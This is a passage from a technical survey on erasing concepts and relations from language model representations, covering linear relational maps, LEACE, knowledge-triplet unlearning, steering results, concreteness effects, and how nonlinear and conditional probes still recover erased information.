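Researchers have therefore looked for relations in the computation that leads from one thing to the other. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". Miles Davis is the subject and the trumpet is the object. Let *s* be the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and *o* the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces them, for one relation *r*, with a matrix and a constant:

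*o* ≈ *W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ

The matrix comes from the model's own derivatives. If *F* is the model's computation from *s* to *o*, then near a particular subject *s*₀

*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀),

where the Jacobian *J* lists how fast each number in *o* changes with each number in *s*. This gives *W* = *J* and *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged both over eight subjects. The result underestimated how far *o* moves, so they also multiplied *W* by a constant, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

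They tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right, and checked how often the map's top token matched the model's. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on most subjects. Adding only a constant to *s*, like the step from "king" to "queen", matched the model less often.

Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Linear maps generally did worst when the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer. An eraser that relies on a linear map would miss these relations even though the model answers correctly.

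Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to change the model's answer from *o* to *o′*. They added *W*ᵣ⁻¹(*o′* − *o*) to the subject's hidden state, using a low-rank pseudo-inverse for *W*ᵣ⁻¹. These edits tended to work for the same relations as the maps did (a correlation of 0.84), which suggests that the model uses the information the map extracts.

How much the constant adds to the matrix depends on the relation. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025), the matrix alone matched GPT-J 90% of the time on 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, and adding the constant raised this to 95%. On other relations, the constant raised the figure from 40% to 61%. For the colours of things in Llama-7b, it raised the figure from 19% to 70%. The constant doesn't depend on the subject, which limits what an edit to the subject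 can achieve. After such an edit, the model might still answer with a colour, but the wrong one.

A poor result from the Jacobian method doesn't prove that a relation is nonlinear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict a model's answer to a question from the hidden state of the text alone. When the question was whether a sentence was in the past, present or future tense, the probe's predictions matched Gemma-2-2B's answers with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The Jacobian method scored 0.48, but it used a different prompt, so the comparison isn't exact. The questions were about properties of whole sentences, such as tense and truth, and didn't cover relations like the one between a company and its CEO.

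### From a relation to a direction

Fixing the object turns a relation into an ordinary concept, such as "located in France", that can have a direction. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) runs the relation's map backwards from the object's hidden states to get a direction for the subject. Sakata and colleagues adapted this method for their taxonomy maps. In Llama2-7b, Chanin and colleagues' directions identified the correct object for 81% of new subjects, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier and 70% for class means. Class means were also worse at changing the model's answers, as in Sakata and colleagues' tests. Swapping one object's direction for another's succeeded 78% of the time with Chanin and colleagues' directions and 55% with class means.

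Chanin and colleagues had to leave out the capital-of relation because it leaves no new examples for a test. Only one city is the capital of France, and it is already used to find the direction for "capital of France". A direction for "located in France" can be tested on the many French cities that weren't used to find it.

### What "removing capital-of" could mean

A developer who wants to remove capital-of could choose any of three edits:

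- Erase from the hidden state of "France" the information that the capital-of map reads.
- Erase the signal, produced by words such as "the capital of", that tells the model which relation to look up.
- Stop the model from giving particular answers, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

Each edit damages different things and leaves different traces of the relation.

### Erasing what the map reads

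The map for one relation often extracts information that other relations also depend on. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained a map for each relation and applied it to the subjects of all the others. Three of the relations linked personal characteristics, university degrees and occupations to a stereotypical gender. Each of these three maps scored about 65% on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did.

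In a larger set of 79 relations, the maps fell into groups that each shared a property, such as gender or country. Each map worked on the other relations in its group but scored zero on relations that shared no property with it. Some of the sharing was superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, because "brightest" often begins with the same token as "bright".

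Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties rather than particular relations. They didn't erase anything, but their results suggest that removing the information that identifies a landmark's country would probably also damage answers about which country a city is in or where a person was born.

For capital-of, the problem is worse, because each country determines its capital and each capital determines its country. If *X* is the hidden state of "France" after an edit, then

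I(*X*; capital) = I(*X*; country).

An edit that removed all information about the capital would therefore leave nothing in that hidden state to distinguish France from Italy. Linear erasure has the same problem. Labelling country names by capital sorts them into the same classes as labelling them by country, so LEACE makes the same edit either way.

This also complicates the test for leakage. A probe trained on every country can learn that the hidden state for "France" goes with the label "Paris", even if the two words never appeared together in the model's training data. The probe then contains the fact, and the hidden state only identifies the country. A fairer test would evaluate the probe on countries left out of its training data.

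### Measuring the overlap between relations

Overlap between the information that two maps read gives a rough prediction of how much erasing one relation will damage another. Each map responds mainly to certain directions in the subject's hidden state. Let *V*_A contain the *r* strongest directions for relation A as its columns, where *r* is now a number of directions. The columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another. If *V*_B does the same for relation B, their overlap is

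‖*V*_Aᵀ *V*_B‖² / *r*,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. The overlap is 1 if both relations read the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular.

Two unrelated subspaces overlap a little by chance. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random unit vector has an average squared component of 1/*d* along any given direction, so its average overlap with a subspace of *r* dimensions is *r*/*d*. For 200 directions in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this chance level is about 0.05. These values are realistic, because Chanin and colleagues used 192 directions in a model of that size.

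Suppose we erase relation A by projecting out every direction in *V*_A. A unit vector in B's subspace can be written as *V*_B*c*, where *c* is also a unit vector. The edit removes ‖*V*_Aᵀ*V*_B*c*‖² of its squared length, and the average of this over all directions *c* equals the overlap. If each relation has 200 directions, and they share 100 while the rest are perpendicular, vectors in B's subspace lose half of their squared length on average. Those of an unrelated relation would lose about 5%.

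The prediction is rough because the measure counts all *r* directions equally. If B's answers depend on only a few directions, B may fail completely if the edit removes them, or work normally if the edit leaves them intact. Correlations also matter, because an edit such as LEACE can use correlated directions to restore part of what it removes. No experiment seems to have tested how well overlap predicts the damage from erasing a relation.

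If each relation uses about 200 directions, the subspaces for many relations must overlap. At most 20 perpendicular subspaces of 200 dimensions fit into 4,096 dimensions, and a language model represents far more than 20 relations.

### Erasing the request

It may be less damaging to leave the hidden state of "France" alone and remove the signal that makes the model retrieve its capital. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for separate parts of Gemma 2 2B that represent countries and relations. They used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states at each layer into features, then linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across a prompt. After they discarded features active in many unrelated texts, the remaining linked features formed small groups, which they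 call components.

The table shows the model's most likely next tokens after "The capital city of China is" and the same prompt for Nigeria, with different components switched off.

| Component switched off | China | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beijing 97% | Abuja 85%, Lagos 11% |
| Country | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% |
| Capital city | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% | Lagos 17%, the 12%, Nigeria 7.1% |

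When the country component is switched off, the model still outputs capitals, but of the wrong countries. Switching off the capital component mostly stops it from outputting the capital, though it still produces words about the right country. The researchers chose the components partly because switching them off had such effects, so these examples alone are weak evidence.

A steering test on differently worded prompts is more convincing. Deng and colleagues switched off the component for the relation in the prompt and strengthened the component for another relation, for instance to make a question about China's language produce its capital. This worked 93% of the time for facts about countries. Swapping the country instead worked 96% of the time, and swapping both the country and the relation worked 90%.

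The method worked less well for relations between words, and it never succeeded in switching the model to synonyms, antonyms or past tenses. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model handles these relations in its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. A developer could not remove such a relation by switching off the kind of component this method uses.

The unintended loss of accuracy also varied. When the researchers switched off components for some facts about countries, the model still answered questions about other countries and facts almost perfectly, and its accuracy at translating words fell only to 93%. Switching off translation components reduced accuracy on other translations to 83%. Components for changing verbs were the least specific, and switching them off reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three kinds of task.

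*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for individual neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on most relations dropped substantially once 3,000 to 10,000 of their neurons were switched off. Accuracy on relations that were not targeted typically remained stable until the number reached that range. The neurons were identified with English prompts, but switching them off usually affected the relation in other languages too.

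Erasing the request leaves the stored facts in place. In Deng and colleagues' example, Beijing was still the third most likely token. A question that avoids the word "capital", such as where China's government is based, might produce the answer through another route. The edit could also stop the model from understanding sentences that mention capitals, although neither study tested this.

### Suppressing the answers

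The remaining option is to train the model not to give the answers. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, describe such a goal in terms of a knowledge graph. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). The things are nodes in the graph, and the relations are edges between them. The target is one node with all its edges, which leads to two requirements:

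- Node unlearning: the model must not name Harry Potter when asked who defeated Voldemort.
- Edge unlearning: the model must not name Hogwarts when asked where Harry Potter studied.

More generally, the model's output must not complete any triplet on the list unless the prompt already contains that triplet.

The researchers find the triplets by asking the model for facts about the target and keeping those that the original model confirms. They then train the model to be less likely to produce these facts, as well as longer descriptions it wrote of the target. They ask again during training to catch facts that the model can still produce.

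They tested this on 30 real people, unlearning one person at a time. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of questions that the edited model still answered correctly, out of those the original model got right. The last column is the average score on general tests, on which the original model scored 62.2. "Plain unlearning" trains the model to make Wikipedia text about the person less likely.

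| Method | Name the target | Facts about the target | Name other people | Facts about others | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 45.0 |
| Triplets and descriptions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Same, asking about each type of relation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 89.1 | 60.6 |

When the method asked the model about each type of relation in turn, it found 88% of the known facts about the target, up from 38%. This more complete list of what to remove also made the removal more precise, with less damage to the model's knowledge of other people. Even so, the model could no longer name other people in about a quarter of the cases where it previously could.

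Removing capital-of would instead mean deleting every edge with that label from the graph while keeping the nodes for France and Paris. The definition extends easily to this case by listing all the capital-of triplets, but Yamashita and colleagues didn't test it. The removal would probably also damage other edges between the same nodes. For example, Paris is also the largest city in France, so training the model not to say "Paris" after a question about France could make it worse at naming the country's largest city.

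These tests also measure only the model's output, which can be wrong even when its hidden states encode the correct answer. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence. The model's top answer was correct for only 2% of these prompts. When the researchers applied the relation's linear map to the hidden state of the subject, such as "England", the top answer was correct 54% of the time. GPT-J had not been through unlearning, but the same check could show whether an unlearned model still encodes the answer.

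### "Next" as a rotation

Some relations, such as "next" for days of the week, connect every item in a set to another item in the same set. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle. It also found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for instance, which day is two days after Monday.

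Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts. A split counts if the parts are independent of each other, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, like different breeds of dog. The coordinates of a point on a circle meet neither condition, because each limits the values the other can take.

On an ideal circle, the next day is a turn of one seventh, or about 51.4°. If *x* is the position of a day and *θ* is this angle, then the next day is *Rx*, where

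*R* = [[cos *θ*, −sin *θ*], [sin *θ*, cos *θ*]].

This has the form of a linear relational embedding with no constant term. Adding a constant vector can't replace it, because the seven steps from one day to the following day all point in different directions and add up to zero. That may be why attempts to represent "next" and "previous" with single vectors have failed.

The rotation uses both dimensions of the circle. So do "previous", "two days after" and simply naming the day, so their overlap with "next" is 1. Erasing both dimensions to remove "next" would also erase the day itself. If Monday is at the rightmost point and the edit removes only the vertical coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday end up at the same point. The model could no longer distinguish the day after Monday from the day before it, but it could still tell both from Wednesday.

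Editing the computation that performs the turn, and leaving the days alone, would avoid this damage. But "next" belongs to a family of related turns, and one member of such a family can easily be inferred from the others. A model that can still find the day eight days after Monday has also found the day after Monday. Christ and colleagues trained a small network to produce the maps for arithmetic relations such as "plus 6". For relations left out of its training, its maps were right 96% of the time on average.

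It is also uncertain how literally to take the rotation. Engels and colleagues reported that positions between the days represent times within a day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate points. When they moved a hidden state steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart on the circle, but mentioning a time of day moved the hidden state by at most 6.3°. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

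If Gupta and colleagues are right, "next" may work more like seven separate facts, such as that Tuesday follows Monday, than like a smooth rotation. Partly rotating the hidden state would then not weaken the relation gradually, because the positions between days have no clear meaning in the model. Gupta and colleagues also point to evidence that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations. Removing such a circle might leave "next" intact.

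### Relations stated in the prompt

A model can also use relations it has never learned, if the prompt states them. Given "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", it can say what Bob eats. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) presents evidence that models find such facts by the order in which the prompt mentions them. The hidden state after a question about Bob points to "the second fact" more than to "Bob".

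The main experiment measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt differed between questions about the first fact and questions about the second. Zhou calls this difference, averaged over many prompts, an ordinal vector. In versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the difference pointed in almost the same direction for new names, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.93. Swapping the order of the two facts reversed the vector.

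Zhou then added ordinal vectors to the hidden state in new prompts with four facts. If the question was about the first person, adding the vector from first to second should make the model answer with the second person's food. This worked in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, while random vectors almost never worked. When one fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", the hidden states followed the order of the facts rather than the order of the names.

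The same vectors work for different relations. A vector fitted only on "eats", once rescaled, performed within five percentage points of the vectors fitted on each of six relations. With four facts, the positions span a three-dimensional subspace, and Zhou reports that the subspaces for different relations nearly coincide. The reported angles imply an average overlap of at least 0.6, against about 0.001 by chance. Erasing this subspace to remove one stated relation would probably disrupt the model's use of the others too.

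The hidden state may still contain information about which relation the question concerns. Zhou's method can't detect it because both questions in each comparison were about the same relation, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels anything that represents that relation. An eraser might still find this information.

A model whose stored knowledge of capital-of has been removed could still read "Paris is the capital of France" in a prompt and use it to answer a question. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the removal. Yamashita and colleagues' definition allows it, because the prompt already contains the triplet. A developer who wants the model to be unable to reason about capitals at all would also have to remove its understanding of the word "capital", and with it the ability to follow ordinary text about governments and countries.

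## Whether less concrete concepts are harder to remove

The equal-means theorem gives no reason to expect "justice" to be harder to remove from a model than "table", because its proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Many people would expect it to be harder because nobody can perceive justice and its instances have little in common. If low concreteness does make removal harder, the difficulty must appear in something the theorem doesn't cover. The labels may be worse, the edit may fail on new kinds of text, nonlinear probes may still detect the concept, or the edit may damage the model's other abilities more.

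No published study seems to have directly tested whether less concrete concepts are harder to remove, by erasing many concepts of varying concreteness from one model with one method and comparing leakage and collateral damage. The closest studies mostly measure either steering or whether a model's vectors encode a concept.

Neither result predicts how well removal would work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers 24 families of two-way concepts, describes concepts that are present in the hidden states but encoded nonlinearly, so the usual steering vector has no effect. Successful steering requires only one path from the hidden state to the output, but removal has to block every path through which the concept affects the output. Weak linear encoding could even make linear erasure easier, since a concept whose classes already have equal means needs no edit.

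### Concept vectors for "antonym" but not for "next"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and 70B for vectors that represent a relation the same way regardless of the prompt's format. Each prompt gave example pairs for a relation, such as "big" and "small" for antonym, and then a new word for the model to pair. The formats included open questions in different languages and multiple choice.

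The researchers compared each attention head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They scored each head by the rank correlation between how similar the two outputs were and whether the two prompts shared a concept. They then added the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads to get a concept vector.

The best head scored 0.75 on the verbal concepts (antonym, category and translation), but no head scored above 0.16 on "previous" and "next". The 70B model could still use these two relations, with 98% accuracy on familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and 62% when it had to find the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence. But on puzzles that required the next letter of an alphabet given in the prompt, accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to 0% with heavily shuffled ones. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the model relies on memorised lists and has no general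 concept of "next".

"Previous" and "next" are described as abstract, but they don't differ from antonyms in concreteness, since nobody can perceive an antonym either. The tasks do differ in how varied they are. Every version of the antonym task asks for the opposite of a word, whereas the versions of "next" range from naming the day after Monday to copying a letter that follows an asterisk.

A low score also doesn't rule out a direction that linear erasure could find. Suppose a head's output is 3*f* + *c*, where *f* represents the format, *c* represents the concept, and all the format and concept vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Two prompts with the same format but different concepts then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while two with the same concept but different formats have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The prompts cluster by format, but a linear probe can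 still read the concept perfectly. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a nonlinear code, such as weekdays arranged in a circle.

They measured encoding for all five concepts but steering only for antonym, and they removed none of them. Their follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), covers seven relations in four models, but not "previous" or "next". It ranks heads once by the same kind of similarity score and once by their effect on the answer. The researchers measured this effect by copying a head's output from a prompt with consistent examples into one with scrambled examples and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In all four models, the top five heads in the two rankings had none in common.

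Vectors from the two sets of heads also steer the model differently. When the 70B Llama model completed a prompt for "salty", the antonym vector taken from the causally important heads on open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The version from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The concept vector, taken from the other set of heads, raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from open English questions and by 35 when it came from multiple-choice questions. An eraser fitted to the more stable representation of "antonym" might therefore miss the heads that contribute most to the answers.

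### Removing concreteness itself

One study includes a removal experiment, but it removes concreteness as a property of words, not a concept that lacks concreteness. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, showed 40 German speakers sets of three nouns and asked which was the odd one out. The 40 nouns gave 9,880 sets, and the choices showed which nouns people treat as similar. The researchers compared these similarities with those between word vectors from fastText, word2vec, GPT-2 and two versions of BERT, taken before the models add any context.

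To remove concreteness, they fitted a regression on other words to predict a word's vector from its concreteness rating, then subtracted the prediction. Agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average. The largest drop, 26% for word2vec, would take its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity changed agreement by less than 7.6%.

The comparison favours concreteness because the researchers chose the nouns from a group that varied widely in concreteness and limited the variation in other properties. Concreteness is also hard to separate from imageability, the ease of forming a mental image of something. The two correlated at 0.93 across the 40 nouns, and removing imageability significantly changed agreement for every model except word2vec.

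The edit probably left some concreteness behind too. It used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates by an amount that depends on a penalty *α*. With standardised ratings for *n* words, a share *α*/(*n* + *α*) of the covariance between vectors and ratings remains in the fitting data. For 771 words, the usual number in this study, a penalty of 77 would leave about 9%. Iaia and colleagues chose the penalty by how well the regression predicted the vectors. Their main test measured agreement with people, which can fall even if a probe can still detect concreteness in the vectors.

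Larger models also seem to represent concreteness along a direction. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) computed this direction from the difference between mean hidden states for nouns with high and low concreteness ratings. In four models, it separated literal uses of a noun, such as a broken window, from figurative ones, such as a window of opportunity, with an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards concreteness increased the number of figurative sentences it rewrote literally from 42 to 71 out of 100. Steering the other way made only 12 of 100 literal sentences figurative. Ghosh and Jiang warn that the direction may include other properties that vary with concreteness.

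These results suggest that removing "justice" may also damage "freedom" and "luck" if ordinary text is the contrast class. Texts about justice are less concrete than ordinary texts, so the difference in means will include some of the concreteness direction. Contrasting them with texts about equally intangible things should reduce this damage. The prediction follows from how linear erasure uses class means, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

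### Less concrete words and changes of context

An eraser has to work on texts it was not fitted on, so how context changes a word's hidden state matters. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others, which asked the model to think of, for instance, the word's sensory properties or a typical situation. They then subtracted the word's hidden state in the neutral prompt from its hidden state in each of the others.

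These shifts had no dominant direction; the strongest explained only 7 to 15% of their variation. The less concrete a word was, the further its shift tended to point from the average shift. The correlation between concreteness and this deviation ranged from −0.21 to −0.41 across four models and three depths. Hu and colleagues had balanced the words so that concreteness was almost unrelated to density, which is how closely words with similar meanings surround a word.

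The study measures only encoding, and the effect is modest, since even a correlation of −0.41 explains about 17% of the variation in ranks. The deviation compares a word with other words in the same context, so it doesn't directly measure how much one word varies between contexts, although Hu and colleagues interpret it that way. Ambiguous words could produce the same pattern, because their sense may change with context.

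If less concrete concepts do move less predictably, erasers for them may work less well on kinds of text they weren't fitted on. Researchers could test this by fitting erasers for "justice" and "table" on news reports, for example, and then probing for both concepts in fiction.

### The layer-span hypothesis

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) proposes that models form abstract concepts over a wider span of layers. If so, an eraser might have to edit more layers to remove them, and each edit can add damage.

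Henry starts with pairs of texts that are meant to differ in whether they express a concept, and measures the separation between the two groups at each layer *l*:

*S*(*l*) = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖ / √(½(*v*₁ + *v*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the groups' mean hidden states, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their total variances. The separation usually rises and falls several times through the network. A zone is a peak and the layers around it, up to the nearest low point on each side. If the hypothesis is right, more abstract concepts should have wider zones.

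The first test used six concepts: certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Across 22 models, the correlation between zone width and abstraction was 0.294. Only about 0.3% of random orderings of the concepts would have fitted their average widths as well, but Henry calls the result exploratory because six concepts are too few for a proper test. In a later run with 17 concepts and 45 models, the correlation was 0.307, which Henry rates as partial support.

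The hypothesis remains weakly supported for two reasons. First, Henry personally ranked the concepts by abstraction, although the original plan was to use an outside standard such as WordNet depth or concreteness ratings. Those standards would have tested different hypotheses, because WordNet depth measures generality and the ratings measure concreteness. Second, the 765 measurements in the larger run come from only 17 concepts, so they are far from independent.

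Zone width is also hard to interpret. Henry's main method divides the whole network into zones, so a concept with a single peak gets a zone that spans every layer, as causation does in the 48-layer GPT-2-XL. A wide zone may therefore mean only that the separation had few distinct peaks. The test measured encoding, so it doesn't show that concepts with wider zones are harder to erase.

### Steering and erasure results by type of concept

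A larger benchmark suggests that intangible concepts do not resist editing, despite the weak steering of research topics. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts at three levels of abstraction. Low-level concepts concern form, such as using emojis or capital letters. Mid-level ones include asking a clarifying question, and high-level ones include adopting the persona of a caring peer. A language model judged whether each response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The table gives success rates for steering with a difference of means.

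| Model | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

Steering with a probe's direction gave the same order. The rates are low partly because they average over many steering strengths, some too weak or too strong. These levels also don't correspond to concreteness. Emojis are easy to see, but "mentions machine learning" counts as high-level because it concerns the topic of the whole response.

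How well a concept can be steered can also depend on how thoroughly researchers search for a good setting. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful direction often exists but works only at certain layers and strengths, which differ between concepts. A benchmark with fixed settings would count such a concept as unsteerable. Even with a search, concepts whose direction varied more between questions reached lower best scores (correlation −0.46). Some failures may have a more basic cause than a poor choice of setting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier tests in which many behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength, and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

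Benchmarks for erasing concepts from image generators provide little evidence about the effect of concreteness, because they mostly test things that people can see. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), which compares 11 methods, proper nouns were often easy to erase, while "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult. These concepts are all concrete but differ in how general they are. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests ten objects and three art styles, and explicitly leaves out verbs, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence.

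### What a fair test would have to control

A difference between "justice" and "table" could have many causes besides concreteness. A fair test would have to control at least these:

- Word frequency: models may encode common concepts better, and a concept's share of the data also affects the size of the edit. The concepts should match on both counts.
- Ambiguity: "root" is concrete in a sentence about trees and much less so in one about square roots. Labels should apply to each use of a word in context.
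- Label noise: people may disagree more about whether a text involves justice than about whether it involves a table.
- Number of classes: linear erasure usually removes more directions for a concept with more classes.
- Dependence of the task on the concept: removing "negation", like removing part of speech, would probably do more harm than removing "table" even if both edits were perfect, so researchers should also measure damage on texts where the concept plays no part.
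- Part of speech and generality: in the ratings that Ghosh and Jiang used, nouns average 3.52 out of 5 for concreteness and adjectives 2.49. A sample of less concrete words will therefore tend to contain more adjectives unless researchers prevent it.
- Effort spent on tuning: each concept should get the same search over layers and settings.

The effect of label noise depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose labellers wrongly mark a share *a* of texts without the concept and miss a share *b* of texts with it, regardless of anything else in the hidden state. If *z* is the true label and *z′* the noisy one, then

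Cov(*h*, *z′*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) · Cov(*h*, *z*).

The covariance shrinks but keeps its direction, so with enough data LEACE makes the same edit as it would with perfect labels (unless *a* + *b* = 1, when the labels carry no information). Random disagreement about "justice" would mainly increase the number of examples the eraser needs.

Systematic mistakes are worse because they change the direction the eraser removes. Henry reports an audit in which 31 people checked pairs of texts that were supposed to differ in whether a concept was present. For moral valence, none of the ten pairs checked was sound, because they contrasted good with bad instead of moral with neutral. An eraser fitted to such pairs would remove the difference between good and bad, but a probe might still easily detect that a text was about morality. Researchers could catch this by fitting the eraser on one group's labels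 and testing it on labels that another group made from its own definition.

A fair test would also need many concepts, because results can vary widely even among similar ones, as they did when Guerner and colleagues erased different kinds of opinion about restaurants. Comparing one concrete concept with one less concrete concept would therefore reveal very little. If the true correlation between concreteness and leakage were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 concepts for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

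## What can still be read after linear erasure

Linear erasure equalises the class means, so no linear probe trained with a convex loss can detect the concept across the whole dataset. Even with perfect labels, the concept can still be read in two ways. A nonlinear probe can use any other difference between the classes, such as their spread. A linear probe may also detect the concept within a subset of inputs that share some other property.

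### What nonlinear probes find

*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a November 2026 paper on sharing the vectors that image models produce, measured how much nonlinear probes recover. One of its datasets was CelebA, which has about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones. The researchers turned the photographs into vectors with four image models, erased one attribute at a time with LEACE, and tried to read it back. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, with ranges across the four models.

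| Probe | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the photographs used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The theorem guarantees the first result, so a developer who reports only that figure has learned nothing about new data. The second result is slightly above chance because class means estimated from a sample are never exact. The error in these estimates grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as the eraser gets more examples. The third result shows that LEACE left much of the information about the attributes in place.

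A classifier trained for another task can also reveal an erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows this with hidden states that fall into four quadrants. Suppose the states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the concept is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. A linear softmax classifier trained on a four-way task whose labels match the quadrants would then reveal the concept, because its answer identifies the quadrant and therefore whether the signs match.

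The paper proves that the predictions of a classifier with enough classes can reveal almost everything about a linearly erased concept, whereas a two-class classifier's predictions reveal little. A language model uses a softmax to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so its choice of token may still reveal a concept that was linearly erased from its final hidden state.

### Conditional leakage

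Conditional leakage is information about a concept that someone can extract from inputs that all have the same label for another task. The main example in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is a hospital that wants to share vectors computed from chest X-rays. The vectors should help others detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of past treatment. These are the counts for 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand:

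| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |

About 39% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 1% of the others. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube without seeing the vector. The researchers call this imputation. Conditional leakage is the information the vector adds to that guess, measured by how well someone can use the vector to pick out the tubes among X-rays with a pneumothorax, or among those without one.

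Linear erasure makes some conditional leakage unavoidable if the task and the concept are correlated and the task stays linearly readable. Take a linear score for pneumothorax, and suppose the condition raises it by 1 on average, with or without a tube. About 88% of X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The average score would therefore be 0.77 higher in the tube group if tubes themselves had no effect. Erasure requires the two averages to match, so tubes must lower the score by 0.77:

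| Average score | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.23 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.77 | 0 |

Someone who knows the diagnosis can now use the score to detect tubes. The score has also become worse at detecting pneumothorax, because a treated pneumothorax scores 0.23, close to the 0 for a lung with neither pneumothorax nor a tube.

The researchers propose a fix called task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. Separately for each diagnosis, it finds the difference between the mean vectors of X-rays with and without a tube, then it removes both directions. The next table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

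| What a probe tries to detect | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among X-rays with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
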